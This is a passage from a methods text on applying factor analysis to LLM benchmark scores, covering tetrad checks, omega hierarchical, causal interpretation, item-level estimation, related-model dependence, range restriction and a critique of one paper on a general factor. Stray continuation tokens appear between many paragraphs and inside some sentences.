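The equations and word-problem tests correlate about equally with other mathematics tests, but the word-problem test correlates much more strongly than the equations test with tests outside mathematics. The ratio of the equations test's correlation to the word-problem test's correlation is (a₁a₃ + b₁b₃)/(a₂a₃ + b₂b₃) with a third mathematics test and a₁/a₂ with a test outside mathematics. These ratios are equal only if a₁/b₁ = a₂/b₂, which is the proportionality constraint, or if test 3 has no group loading. The bifactor model still requires the ratio to be 0.75 for every test outside mathematics.

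A failed ratio check is evidence against the correlated-factor and second-order models in their simple form, but not necessarily for a bifactor model. If mathematics tests 1 and 3 shared an answer format that added 0.10 to their correlation, the ratio within the group would be 0.73/0.56, or 1.30, even without a general factor.

Studies that use one total score per benchmark can often run only the product check, because the ratio check needs three indicators of the same ability and a benchmark that is the only one in its subject provides just one. The Open LLM Leaderboard has six totals, so the product check can be run on 15 different sets of four totals.

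### Tetrads

Both checks test tetrad constraints, which go back to Spearman. A tetrad is the difference between two products of covariances among four tests, and it "vanishes" if that difference is zero. Any four tests have three tetrads, and if two of them vanish, so does the third. Spearman devoted an appendix of *The Abilities of Man* (1927) to the proof of the criterion and the sampling error of a tetrad difference. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008) proved in *Algebraic Factor Analysis* that every equation a one-factor model imposes on the covariances follows from its tetrads. The model also imposes inequalities, so correlations can satisfy all the tetrad constraints and still require an impossible loading above 1.

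With several factors, the number of vanishing tetrads depends on which groups the four tests come from. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, list the basic cases. Four tests of one factor give three vanishing tetrads. Three tests of one factor and one of another also give three, "no matter how the latents are related" (latents being factors), and two tests of each give exactly one. Applied to the twelve-test example, the same reasoning gives these counts:

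| Where the four tests come from | One general factor | Correlated factors | Second-order | Bifactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Three from one group, one from another | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two from one group, two from another | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two from one group, one from each of two others | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product check is the top row and the ratio check is the row below it. The remaining two rows separate the one-factor model from the other three. The second-order model is a special case of both the correlated-factor model and the bifactor model, so it has every vanishing tetrad that either of them has. A correlated bifactor model generally implies no vanishing tetrads. Its constraints involve products of three correlations, which Yang and colleagues call sextads.

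In real data no tetrad is exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide whether it is further from zero than chance would produce. Drton and colleagues divide the sample tetrad by its estimated standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. In the example of freely correlated factors, the largest and smallest products for the best tests differ by 0.092. If the scores are normally distributed and the LLMs are unrelated to one another, that difference is about 0.9 standard errors with the 29 LLMs in Burnell and colleagues' sample and 3.9 with the 591 in Ilić and Gignac's. Reaching two standard errors from these four tests alone takes about 155 LLMs.

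The ratio check needs similar numbers in the example with equations and word problems, where the tetrad is 0.101, but that example has large group loadings. The tetrad equals a₄b₃(a₂b₁ − a₁b₂), where a₄ is the code test's general loading, so halving all the group loadings in mathematics cuts the tetrad to a quarter. The more a general factor dominates the scores, the harder it is to tell whether that factor acts on the tests directly or through the group abilities. This is an obstacle for LLMs because their scores are so highly correlated.

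Twelve tests have 1,485 tetrads. A second-order model implies that 729 of them vanish, but most of these are redundant, and the number of independent ones equals the model's degrees of freedom. Confirmatory tetrad analysis, which Bollen and Ting introduced in 1993, tests a set of independent tetrads together. *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis* (Ryoo and Hwang, 2017) describes the procedure. The analyst lists the tetrads that should vanish under the model, computes them from the sample, and combines them into one statistic that accounts for their sampling errors and the correlations among those errors. If the model is true, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution. When one model's vanishing tetrads are a subset of another's, the difference between the two statistics tests whether the extra tetrads vanish. For the second-order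 and correlated-factor models, this difference test amounts to applying the product check to all twelve tests at once.

The vanishing tetrad test can mislead when samples are very large or small. Ryoo and Hwang applied it to ratings of 18,174 children's social skills and found that it rejected both a two-factor and a four-factor model. They point out that trivial differences become significant in samples that large. *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads* (Bollen and Ting, 1998) uses simulations to show that the statistic departs further from its theoretical distribution as the sample gets smaller and the number of tetrads grows. Analyzing single benchmark items requires a further adjustment because the answers are either right or wrong, and *Model Fit in Structural Equation Models with Censored, Ordinal, and Dichotomous Variables* (Hipp and Bollen, 2003) proposes a version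 of the test for such data.

Tetrads can also help to find the groups. Yang and colleagues use an algorithm that puts tests in the same group only if nearly all the tetrads with three or more members from that group pass a statistical test for vanishing. It drops tests that fit no group, such as a mathematics benchmark that also depends on reading. The analyst doesn't have to supply the number of groups. The algorithm assumes that a tetrad vanishes only when the structure makes it vanish. A tetrad is very unlikely to vanish exactly by coincidence, but it may come close, and a bifactor model with almost proportional loadings will look like a second-order model in any sample of ordinary size.

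### What a total score and a subscore measure

Leaderboards usually publish an overall score and a score for each area. What these scores mean depends on which structure holds. In the earlier second-order example, the group factors load 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 on g, and the overall score is taken here to be the sum of the twelve standardised scores.

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance of a total score that is due to the general factor. It takes three steps to compute:

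- Each test's general loading is its own loading times that of its group. The three mathematics tests have 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63, which add up to 2.16. The sums for the other groups are 1.92, 1.92 and 0.96. All twelve add up to 6.96, so g contributes 6.96² = 48.44 to the variance of the total.
- The parts of the group abilities that g does not explain contribute 2.4²(1 − γ²) each, where 2.4 is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 and γ is the group's loading on g. The four contributions are 1.09, 2.07, 2.07 and 4.84, or 10.08 together.
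- The residual variances in each group are 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51, and over four groups they add up to 4.24.

The variance of the total score is the sum, 62.76, and omega hierarchical is 48.44/62.76, or 0.77. The same calculation for one group at a time shows how each subscore's variance divides among the factors and error. Psychometricians often call the group factor's share, after the general factor is taken out, omega hierarchical for the subscale.

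| Score | Share due to g | Share due to group factors, independent of g | Share due to residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Code | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Reliability in the ordinary sense is the share of variance that isn't residual, and it is 5.76/6.82, or 0.84, for all four subscores. Most of the mathematics subscore's reliable variance comes from general ability. Only 16% of its total variance is specific to mathematics, no more than the residuals contribute, so a developer who already knows an LLM's general level learns little from this subscore. The instruction-following subscore adds much more, since 71% of its variance is specific to instruction following.

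The mathematics subscore can still be a good measure of mathematics. Someone choosing an LLM for mathematical work wants to know its overall mathematical ability, whether that comes from g or from the purely mathematical part. An LLM two standard deviations above average on g and average on the purely mathematical part is 1.8 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability. An LLM that is average on g and one standard deviation above average on the purely mathematical part is only 0.44 standard deviations above average. Dunn and McCray cite earlier work showing how to combine the general and group loadings of a bifactor model into a subscore of this kind.

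Dunn and McCray analysed 17,227 people's answers to 25 grammar and 25 vocabulary questions from an English exam. A model with two correlated factors fitted better than a model with one, but the two factors correlated 0.88, and moving from one factor to two changed people's scores by an average of about one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. In the bifactor model, the average loading was 0.50 on the general factor and only 0.21 and 0.25 on the group factors. Dunn and McCray concluded that reporting grammar and vocabulary separately would add little, despite the better fit. A few vocabulary questions had group loadings above 0.5. The vocabulary questions came in blocks of five with a common list of possible answers, so the format may explain some of their shared variance.

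Omega hierarchical depends on the choice of tests as well as on the LLMs. In the example, dropping the three instruction-following tests raises it from 0.77 to 0.81, though the LLMs' abilities are unchanged. It also assumes that a general factor exists. With the freely correlated factors from the product check, the group factors together explain 93% of the variance of the total, the same as in the second-order case. The total is then just as reliable, but it is an average of four related abilities, and omega hierarchical has no meaning.

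Omega hierarchical can even be arbitrary. With the loadings used here, the three equivalent solutions of the correlated bifactor model described earlier would give it values of 0.82, 0.46 and 0 for the same data.

### If the structures are causal

Yang and colleagues treat the factors in such models as real features that cause the scores. On that reading, a structure also predicts how changing an LLM will affect its scores. The predictions depend on which factor the change acts on, which the structure doesn't specify. Suppose that enlarging an LLM raises g by one standard deviation, and that tuning it on mathematics data raises only its mathematical ability by one standard deviation in the second-order model, or only the mathematics group factor in the bifactor model. The table gives the resulting gains in standard deviations of each test, calculated from the earlier loadings.

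| Test | Enlarged, second-order | Tuned, second-order | Enlarged, bifactor | Tuned, bifactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 (equations) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics 2 (word problems) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Code test | 0.72 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

In the second-order model, both changes affect the mathematics tests through mathematical ability, so they produce gains in the same proportions, 9 to 8 to 7. In the bifactor model, the proportions can differ, because size helps most with the word problems and tuning helps most with the equations. Comparing the gains from the two changes is therefore an experimental version of the ratio check.

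Neither model predicts that the tuning will improve code, even though mathematics and code correlate 0.72 in the second-order example. That correlation comes from g, which the tuning doesn't change. If code does improve, either the training raised g, in which case knowledge and instruction following should improve too, or mathematical ability affects code in a way the structure omits. Hardy and colleagues summarise the structure with independent group factors as "no meaningful cross-domain transfer". The second-order and bifactor models also imply no transfer from training that acts on one group alone, so finding none wouldn't favour independent abilities over either model.

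Independent group factors rule out a broad effect of size. If larger LLMs were better at both mathematics and code, the two abilities would correlate across any sample that mixed large and small LLMs, unless some other cause cancelled the effect. So at most one of the four abilities can depend on size.

The one-factor model makes the strongest prediction about tuning. It has no separate factor for mathematical ability, so training either raises g, which raises all twelve scores in proportion to their loadings, or changes the residuals of particular tests. If only the three mathematics tests improved, the model could represent this only as three unrelated improvements.

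The correlated-factor model predicts little about either change. Size could affect each of the four abilities by any amount, and a gain in one ability may or may not spread to the others. The model firmly predicts only that gains within a group are proportional to the loadings. A second-order model in which size acts only through g is far more specific. If size correlates 0.5 with g, it must correlate 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 with the four group abilities. When Hardy and colleagues estimated such effects, they found that increasing size did not help equally across benchmarks. An analyst can also let size act directly on some of the group abilities, but not on all four in addition to g, because four correlations can't determine five effects.

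The models also predict how a new benchmark will correlate with existing tests. Suppose a new mathematics benchmark correlates 0.54 with mathematics test 1. In the second-order model, its loading must be 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. This loading determines its correlations with the other eleven tests, including 0.48 and 0.42 with the remaining mathematics tests and 0.39 with the best code test. The correlated-factor model works the same way, with its own factor correlations. In a bifactor model, the new benchmark has two unknown loadings, so predicting its correlations with ten of the tests requires knowing its correlations with the other two, one inside mathematics and one outside.

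If g is the only link between factors, a new subject's correlation with one existing factor determines its correlations with the others. Suppose that several tests of legal knowledge define a law factor that correlates 0.45 with mathematics. The law factor must then load 0.5 on g and correlate 0.40 with knowledge, 0.40 with code and 0.20 with instruction following. If law instead correlated more strongly with knowledge than with mathematics, as seems plausible, the result would contradict this prediction. A correlated-factor model could fit any result because it would add four free correlations.

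A realistic reading of g also implies that the loadings of existing benchmarks should stay the same when new ones are added. Yang and colleagues argue that factors cause their indicators and are not defined by them, so changing the indicators need only affect how well the factor is measured. If adding a few coding benchmarks noticeably changed the general loadings of the mathematics tests, it would be hard to maintain that g was the same ability before and after.

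### Why correlations can't settle the causal questions

Predicting how tuning on one ability will affect another requires knowing the causal direction, which their correlation doesn't show. Suppose mathematical ability and coding ability correlate 0.80. If mathematical ability affects coding ability, perhaps because LLMs reuse the same reasoning steps in programs, tuning on mathematics would raise coding ability by 0.80 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in mathematics. If coding ability instead affects mathematical ability, or a common source affects both, the same tuning would leave coding ability unchanged. All three explanations imply the same correlation matrix. Four abilities can be arranged in 24 causal orders, with arrows running from earlier abilities to later ones, and every order can reproduce the six correlations exactly. Ryoo and Hwang's models of social skills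 include one in which parents' and teachers' ratings measure two correlated factors, and an equivalent one in which the parent-rated factor affects the teacher-rated one.

The ratio check can't help, because the tetrads behind it vanish however the factors are related. Silva and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it lets them identify groups of indicators without knowing how the factors affect one another. They add that once each factor has at least three clean indicators, causal search methods can extract some information about those effects. For example, if mathematics and instruction following were unrelated among LLMs with equal knowledge, that would be evidence against the two being independent causes of knowledge. But mathematics could still affect instruction following through knowledge, instruction following could affect mathematics through knowledge, or knowledge could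 affect both. Even this limited inference depends on assumptions about which common causes could have been left out.

The product check can't establish that a general ability exists either. *A Gaggle of g's* recounts the long dispute between Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Thomson first used dice to show that overlapping group factors can produce Spearman's regular pattern of correlations, and later replaced the group factors with a large number of small "bonds". Suppose there are thousands of small, independent processes of equal importance, and three tests draw at random on 81%, 64% and 49% of them. The expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares, so the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same as in the one-factor example. Any further test that samples at random will also obey the product rule, so all the tetrads will vanish, apart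 from sampling error, even though there is no general ability.

The two accounts predict different effects of training in LLMs. If g is one capacity, improving it helps with every test. If g is the overlap between the sets of small skills that different tests draw on, training on mathematics improves the skills that mathematics tests use, and code benefits to the extent that it uses the same skills. Some transfer would be normal, but the amount would depend on the training set.

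Finally, the correlations come from differences between LLMs, so they may not predict the effect of changing one LLM. A company with more money may buy more computing power, better data and more careful tuning. Its LLMs would then be better at everything, and g would partly measure the company's resources. Enlarging one of its LLMs while holding the data and tuning fixed could raise its scores much less than the loadings on g suggest. Researchers can test this directly by changing one thing at a time. They can train several sizes of LLM on the same data, or tune copies of one LLM on a single subject, and compare the gains on all the tests with the profiles that each structure predicts.

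## The data: scores, item responses and a sample of related LLMs

Every study in this field starts from an evaluation log, which records how each LLM answered each question. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, gave every LLM the same questions and marked the answers. The log that Hardy and colleagues analysed holds almost 88 million answers from about 4,240 LLMs to 20,743 questions in six benchmarks. Researchers can fit a statistical model to the individual right and wrong answers or to total scores calculated from them.

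The scoring rules affect what the scores mean. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the harness treats the option to which an LLM assigns the highest probability as its answer. An LLM therefore cannot leave a question blank, and an LLM that cannot do the tasks still scores at chance level. The leaderboard publishes only a total BBH score, so Kearns used the log to compute separate accuracies for 19 BBH tasks. Kearns dropped 181 of the 4,576 LLMs because their results were incomplete, which left a table of 4,395 rows and 19 columns.

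### Benchmark totals

Six total scores are too few for many of the models described above. Splitting benchmarks into parts gives more indicators, but scores on small parts are noisy. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, assembled twelve tests from an earlier version of the leaderboard. The shortest has 29 items and the longest has 10,042. If an LLM has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points on the shortest test and 0.5 on the longest.

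Totals also have floors and ceilings. In Ilić and Gignac's data, half of the LLMs solved fewer than 9% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, while half scored above 82% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. GSM8K therefore hardly separates the weaker LLMs, and HellaSwag hardly separates the stronger ones. A factor model represents the relationship between ability and score as a straight line, but that relationship must flatten near a floor or ceiling.

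The bend lowers correlations between easy and hard tests. Take five LLMs whose scores depend on one ability and nothing else, with no noise, and let both tests follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve:

| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard test | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The two tests correlate at 0.79, although they measure the same thing. Two tests of equal difficulty would correlate perfectly. With several easy tests and several hard ones, an analyst would find two factors that correlate at 0.79 and might call them "basic" and "advanced" reasoning.

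One remedy is the logit transformation, which straightens the curve. If B is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion that guessing would give, the transformed score is

B′ = log[(B − c)/(1 − B)]

Kearns's version adds two constants per test, which change only the unit and zero point of the transformed score. With four answer options, c is 0.25. A rise from 90% to 95% then adds 0.77 to the transformed score, compared with 0.27 for a rise from 60% to 65%. In the five-LLM example, where c is zero, the transformation brings the correlation back to 1.

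The formula is undefined for an LLM that scores at or below chance or gets a perfect score. Many BBH tasks have two options, and an LLM that guesses will score below 50% on about half of them. The analyst has to move such scores inside the limits or drop them, and scores just inside the limits become extreme values that are largely due to luck. The formula also treats all questions in a test as equally difficult, which Kearns acknowledges is a simplification.

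In Kearns's exploratory analysis with five factors, the transformation lowered the RMSEA, a common index of misfit, from 0.088 to 0.062. It also spread the explained variance more evenly across the factors. The largest factor accounted for 72% of that variance with raw percentages, while the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% with transformed scores. These shares depend partly on the rotation, but the change is a reason to distrust any dominant factor found only in raw percentages.

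### Right-or-wrong items

With single items the straight line fails completely, because the score can only be 0 or 1. The threshold version of the factor model therefore applies the equation to the unobserved response behind each answer, y\*:

y\* = ν + λη + ε, and the answer is right when y\* > τ

The threshold τ (tau) is high for a hard item and low for an easy one. The factor model then describes the correlations between the y\* values rather than between the answers.

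Ordinary correlations between 0/1 answers depend heavily on difficulty. If 90% of LLMs solve one item and 10% solve another, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.11, even if everyone who solves the hard item also solves the easy one. A tetrachoric correlation avoids this limit. It is the correlation between two normally distributed y\* variables that would produce the observed table of right and wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 LLMs answer two items:

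| | Item 2 right | Item 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 right | 400 | 100 |
| Item 1 wrong | 100 | 400 |

Half of the LLMs solve each item, so both thresholds lie at the mean of y\*. The share of LLMs that solve both items is then 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ (rho) is the tetrachoric correlation. A share of 0.40 gives ρ = 0.81, while the ordinary correlation of the same answers is 0.60.

A tetrachoric correlation assumes that the responses underlying two items are normally distributed. Data from a single pair of items can't test this assumption, because two thresholds and one correlation reproduce any two-by-two table exactly, whether or not it holds. Very hard items can also leave cells of the table empty, which pushes the estimate to 1 or −1. This may happen on the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark, where the average item was solved only 12% of the time. Analysts also estimate each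 pair separately, so the correlations may be inconsistent with one another. If item 1 correlates 0.9 with both item 2 and item 3, those two must correlate at least 0.62 with each other, but separate estimates don't guarantee this.

Guessing is harder to handle with item responses than with total scores. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and its average item has a success rate of 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the right answers must therefore be lucky, which weakens the correlations between items. Hardy and colleagues' equations have no term for guessing, so low loadings on GPQA items could reflect luck as well as a lack of common content.

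### What the estimators minimise or maximise

Ilić and Gignac analyzed total scores using maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed covariance matrix most probable if the scores are normally distributed. Hardy and colleagues used two methods to analyze item responses and compared the results.

Diagonally weighted least squares starts from the tetrachoric correlations and minimises

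F = Σ (r − ρ)²/v

The sum runs over all pairs of items, where r is a pair's tetrachoric correlation, ρ is the correlation that the model implies, and v is the estimated sampling variance of r. A gap of 0.04 between r and ρ contributes 4 to the sum when the standard error of r is 0.02, while a gap of 0.10 contributes only 1.6 when the standard error is 0.08. A full weighting would also use the covariances between the sampling errors. Sixty items have 1,770 correlations, so the full table of weights would have more than 1.5 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well. The diagonal method uses only the 1,770 variances to find the parameters.

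Full-information estimation skips the correlations and works with each LLM's whole pattern of answers. It maximises

L = Π ∫ P(answers | η) φ(η) dη

For each LLM, the integral averages the probability of its answers over all possible factor values, weighted by how common those values are (φ). The likelihood is the product of these averages over all LLMs. With seven factors, approximating the integral using only ten values of each would take ten million terms per LLM. Hardy and colleagues therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings Robbins–Monro algorithm, which draws plausible factor values at random, moves the parameters in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeats with smaller and smaller moves.

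The two methods need different data. Hardy and colleagues excluded any item with missing answers for the first method, and items that every LLM got right or every LLM got wrong for the second. Agreement between the methods is some evidence that the computation is correct, but it isn't evidence that the LLMs are independent of one another, because both methods assume this.

### When estimation fails

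An estimation program starts from a guess and adjusts it until no small change improves the fit. If the program never reaches that point, any numbers it prints are not valid estimates. This can happen because the sample is too small, the model fits the data poorly, or the model is barely identified, like a correlated bifactor model with nearly proportional loadings. Studies that fit the same model to many samples of items should report how often estimation failed, because the successful runs may be the ones where the items happened to suit the model.

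A subtler warning is a negative residual variance, called a Heywood case. The earlier example with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 produces one. Its loading of 1.13 implies that the factor explains 128% of a variable's variance, which leaves an impossible residual variance of −0.28.

Sampling error can produce a negative residual variance estimate when the true value is close to zero, but an estimate significantly below zero indicates that the model is wrong. Ilić and Gignac fitted a second-order model with four group factors and rejected the solution because two of those factors had significantly negative residual variances. Fixing these variances at zero would have removed the warning sign without correcting the model.

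In an exploratory analysis with two factors that correlated 0.78, Ilić and Gignac found a loading of 1.07 for HellaSwag and took it as a sign of instability. When factors are correlated, a test can have a loading slightly above 1 if its other loading is negative. This usually means that the two factors are hard to distinguish statistically.

### Related LLMs counted as independent

All these estimators assume that each row of the table is an independent draw from a population. This is roughly true of people who take a test alone, but clearly false of the LLMs on the leaderboard. Training a large LLM from scratch is expensive, so most contributors start from a base LLM that a company has released. They fine-tune it (train it a little further), merge it with a related LLM by combining their parameters, or compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. Many rows therefore aren't independent,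 which Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication.

The simplest consequence of treating related LLMs as independent is false precision. If every LLM in a table appeared ten times, the correlations would stay the same, but their standard errors would shrink by a factor of 3.2 and the chi-square statistic would be ten times as large. Related LLMs that aren't exact copies have a weaker version of this effect. If a sample had 4,000 fine-tunes, 40 from each of 100 base LLMs, and 80% of the variance in a score lay between bases, the average score would be only as precise as it would be with 124 independent LLMs.

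Families of related models can also create correlations. Suppose mathematics and instruction following are unrelated. Five hundred entries descend from many different bases and average zero on both. Another 500 descend from one base that is two standard deviations better at both. The correlation is zero within each half but 0.5 in the whole table. If the shared base had been two standard deviations better at mathematics and two worse at instruction following, the correlation would have been −0.5. A significance test that assumes independent entries counts the 500 descendants as 500 pieces of evidence, even though their shared advantage comes from one base.

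Related LLMs may inherit the same mistakes on individual items. Hardy and colleagues show what happens when a factor model leaves out a trait on which LLMs differ, such as difficulty with a particular answer format. If the trait has variance σ² and affects items a and b with strengths bₐ and b_b, it adds bₐb_bσ² to their covariance. Either the factors don't account for this added covariance and local independence fails, or they absorb the trait and a factor takes on an unintended meaning.

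The LLMs are clustered at several levels. The 4,576 entries on the leaderboard represent 64 architectures, or about 70 entries each on average, and an architecture can include many base LLMs. LLMs also cluster by contributor, because a team tends to reuse its training data and methods. Hardy and colleagues attribute about 9% of the variance in benchmark scores to contributors and 4% to architectures. Holding out whole families would test a statistical model better than holding out a random tenth of the LLMs, because most LLMs in a random tenth will have close relatives in the other nine tenths.

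### How Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies

Ilić and Gignac downloaded 3,862 leaderboard entries on 8 March 2024. They noted that there is no agreed definition of a distinct LLM, and described a range from new architectures trained from scratch to outright clones. They then cut the list in stages:

- A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, which groups cases that lie close together, reduced the 3,862 entries to 2,680. Ilić and Gignac chose its settings by watching how it treated known groups of slight variants.
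- Three months later, 264 of these LLMs had disappeared from the site. Two others had names that differed only in a capital letter, and the newer entry stayed. That left 2,415.
- From the 2,415, they removed 816 that looked too similar by name and size, which gave a sample of 1,599.
- Starting again from the 2,415, they applied a mechanical rule. Two LLMs counted as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and one name could be turned into the other with 20 single-character edits or fewer. This gave a sample of 591.

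They found highly similar results in the samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 LLMs. This is good evidence that the findings weren't due to near-copies with similar names.

The filtering is weaker evidence of independence, because the rules use names and sizes rather than descent. Any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other, so the last rule can remove unrelated LLMs of the same size. It can also keep two fine-tunes of the same base if their names are long and different. The median size in the smallest sample was 7.24 billion parameters, the size of Mistral 7B, a popular base LLM at the time. This suggests that many of its descendants remained. Including only one LLM per base would be a stricter check, but the sample would be far smaller.

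### Who is in the sample

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed to submissions on 13 March 2025. Kearns reports that its creators said the six benchmarks no longer captured progress in reasoning and agentic work. The leaderboard contains only open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, and they range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. It omits the leading commercial LLMs and all LLMs released since it closed. Its strengths are its size, the common test procedure and the rule that nobody could withdraw a published result.

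Newer tables include frontier LLMs but have far fewer rows. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses 156 LLMs from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests LLMs. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses 421 configurations of frontier systems, which may include the same LLM at several settings. It also describes a scale from 2025 that joins 38 benchmarks across 179 LLMs. The scale fills the gaps between benchmarks by assuming a single capability, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

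Krakauer took most scores from developers' own reports. Of the 546 cells in the table, 246 are filled, which is 45% (the paper gives 42%). Thirty of the 39 LLMs have a score for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only four have one for IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. The gaps aren't random, because developers choose which results to publish. If they omit a benchmark on which an LLM did worse than its general level would suggest, the remaining scores will make its performance look more consistent than it is.

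Selection also affects which LLMs are public. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of LLMs in use changes quickly. Kearns therefore doubts that there is a stable population to which results from any sample could generalise.

### The range of ability

The same tests can correlate strongly in one group of LLMs and weakly in another. Suppose two tests each load 0.8 on g in a reference sample. The general factor then contributes 0.64 to each test's variance and the residual 0.36, and the tests correlate 0.64. If the tests work in the same way in another sample, their correlation will be lower if the LLMs are more alike in general ability and higher if they are more varied.

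| Standard deviation of g | General variance | Residual variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| As in the reference sample | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Twice as large | 2.56 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The tests and the organisation of abilities are the same in all three rows. Omega hierarchical and the first component's share of variance also change with the range. Comparisons between samples should therefore use unstandardised loadings, which show how many points a test score rises per fixed unit of ability and stay at 0.8 in every row.

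Differences in tests and samples complicate comparisons between LLMs and people. Ilić and Gignac's LLM tests correlate 0.73 on average, against 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the LLM tests' high reliability and similar content may explain part of the difference. The wider range of ability among LLMs is probably another reason. A leaderboard includes LLMs that score barely above chance and others near the ceiling, whereas human studies usually compare people of similar age. A human sample that pooled young children with adults would also show a stronger g.

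Including only LLMs with a high total score lowers the correlations further, because an LLM that is weak in mathematics is then included only if it is strong elsewhere. The correlations can even become negative when all abilities are positively related among LLMs in general.

### The rise and fall of g

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026) examines whether the general factor has changed over time. It uses principal components, so its shares of variance aren't estimates from a factor model. In its core analysis, mentioned earlier, the first component explained 90% of the variance. That analysis covers the 19 LLMs with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and HumanEval, a programming test. The weakest is Llama 2 70B Chat from July 2023 and the strongest is o1-preview from September 2024.

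Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one passage Krakauer attributes 28 positive correlations to six benchmarks, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairwise correlations. The 28 belong to the set of eight described earlier. The set of six includes a correlation of 0.04, between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Krakauer gives the mean of the ten correlations among the five core benchmarks as 0.82, the same as for the set of eight, but a first component with 90% of the variance and nearly equal weights implies a mean of about 0.875.

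Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores to see how far the improvement of LLMs over time explains these correlations. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in the scores. The remaining differences still correlated 0.71 on average, and the first component explained 77% of their variance. Improvement over time therefore accounts for only part of the first component's strength in this sample.

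Krakauer also split the LLMs by release date, leaving out GPQA Diamond so that 22 had complete scores.

| Released | LLMs | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, g rose while all developers took the same approach of building larger LLMs and using more data, and fell when they began to specialise, for example in LLMs that reason at length before answering. The samples are too small to establish this. With eight LLMs, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.53 to 0.98. With seven, the interval for 0.73 runs from −0.05 to 0.96. For the last period, Krakauer reports a second component with a variance of 1.88, where each benchmark has a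 variance of 1. That can't be right, because the first component accounts for 64% of a total variance of 4, which leaves only 1.44 for all other components.

A narrower range of ability could also explain the decline. A 45% drop in the standard deviation of ability would lower the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 without any change in structure, according to the formula behind the table in the previous section. Such a drop is plausible because the third period lasted about half as long as the second and the leading LLMs were nearing the ceiling on several benchmarks.

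Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations among the core benchmarks are then negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. But removing a component with equal weights makes the remainders sum to zero for every LLM. With five benchmarks, their correlations must then average about −0.25, even if one ability explains everything and no trade-offs exist. The exceptions are more informative, with correlations of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. These pairs may share something beyond g, but with only 19 LLMs, several of them from the same developers, they are only candidates for group factors.

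## How fit is judged

An estimation program finds the best parameters for whatever model the analyst specifies, even a wrong one. To judge the fitted model, the analyst has to measure how far its implied covariance matrix, Σ, is from S, the covariance matrix of the observed scores.

### The chi-square test

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that minimise this discrepancy:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

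Here |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, a number that shrinks as standardised indicators become more strongly correlated. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and p is the number of indicators. If Σ equals S, the two logarithms cancel, the trace equals p, and F is zero. The test statistic is F times the sample size (some programs use N instead of N − 1):

χ² = (N − 1)F

If the model is exactly true, the scores are normally distributed and the LLMs are independent, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, and its average equals the number of degrees of freedom. With 44 degrees of freedom, it exceeds 60.5 only 5% of the time, so an analyst testing at the 5% level rejects the model if the statistic is above 60.5.

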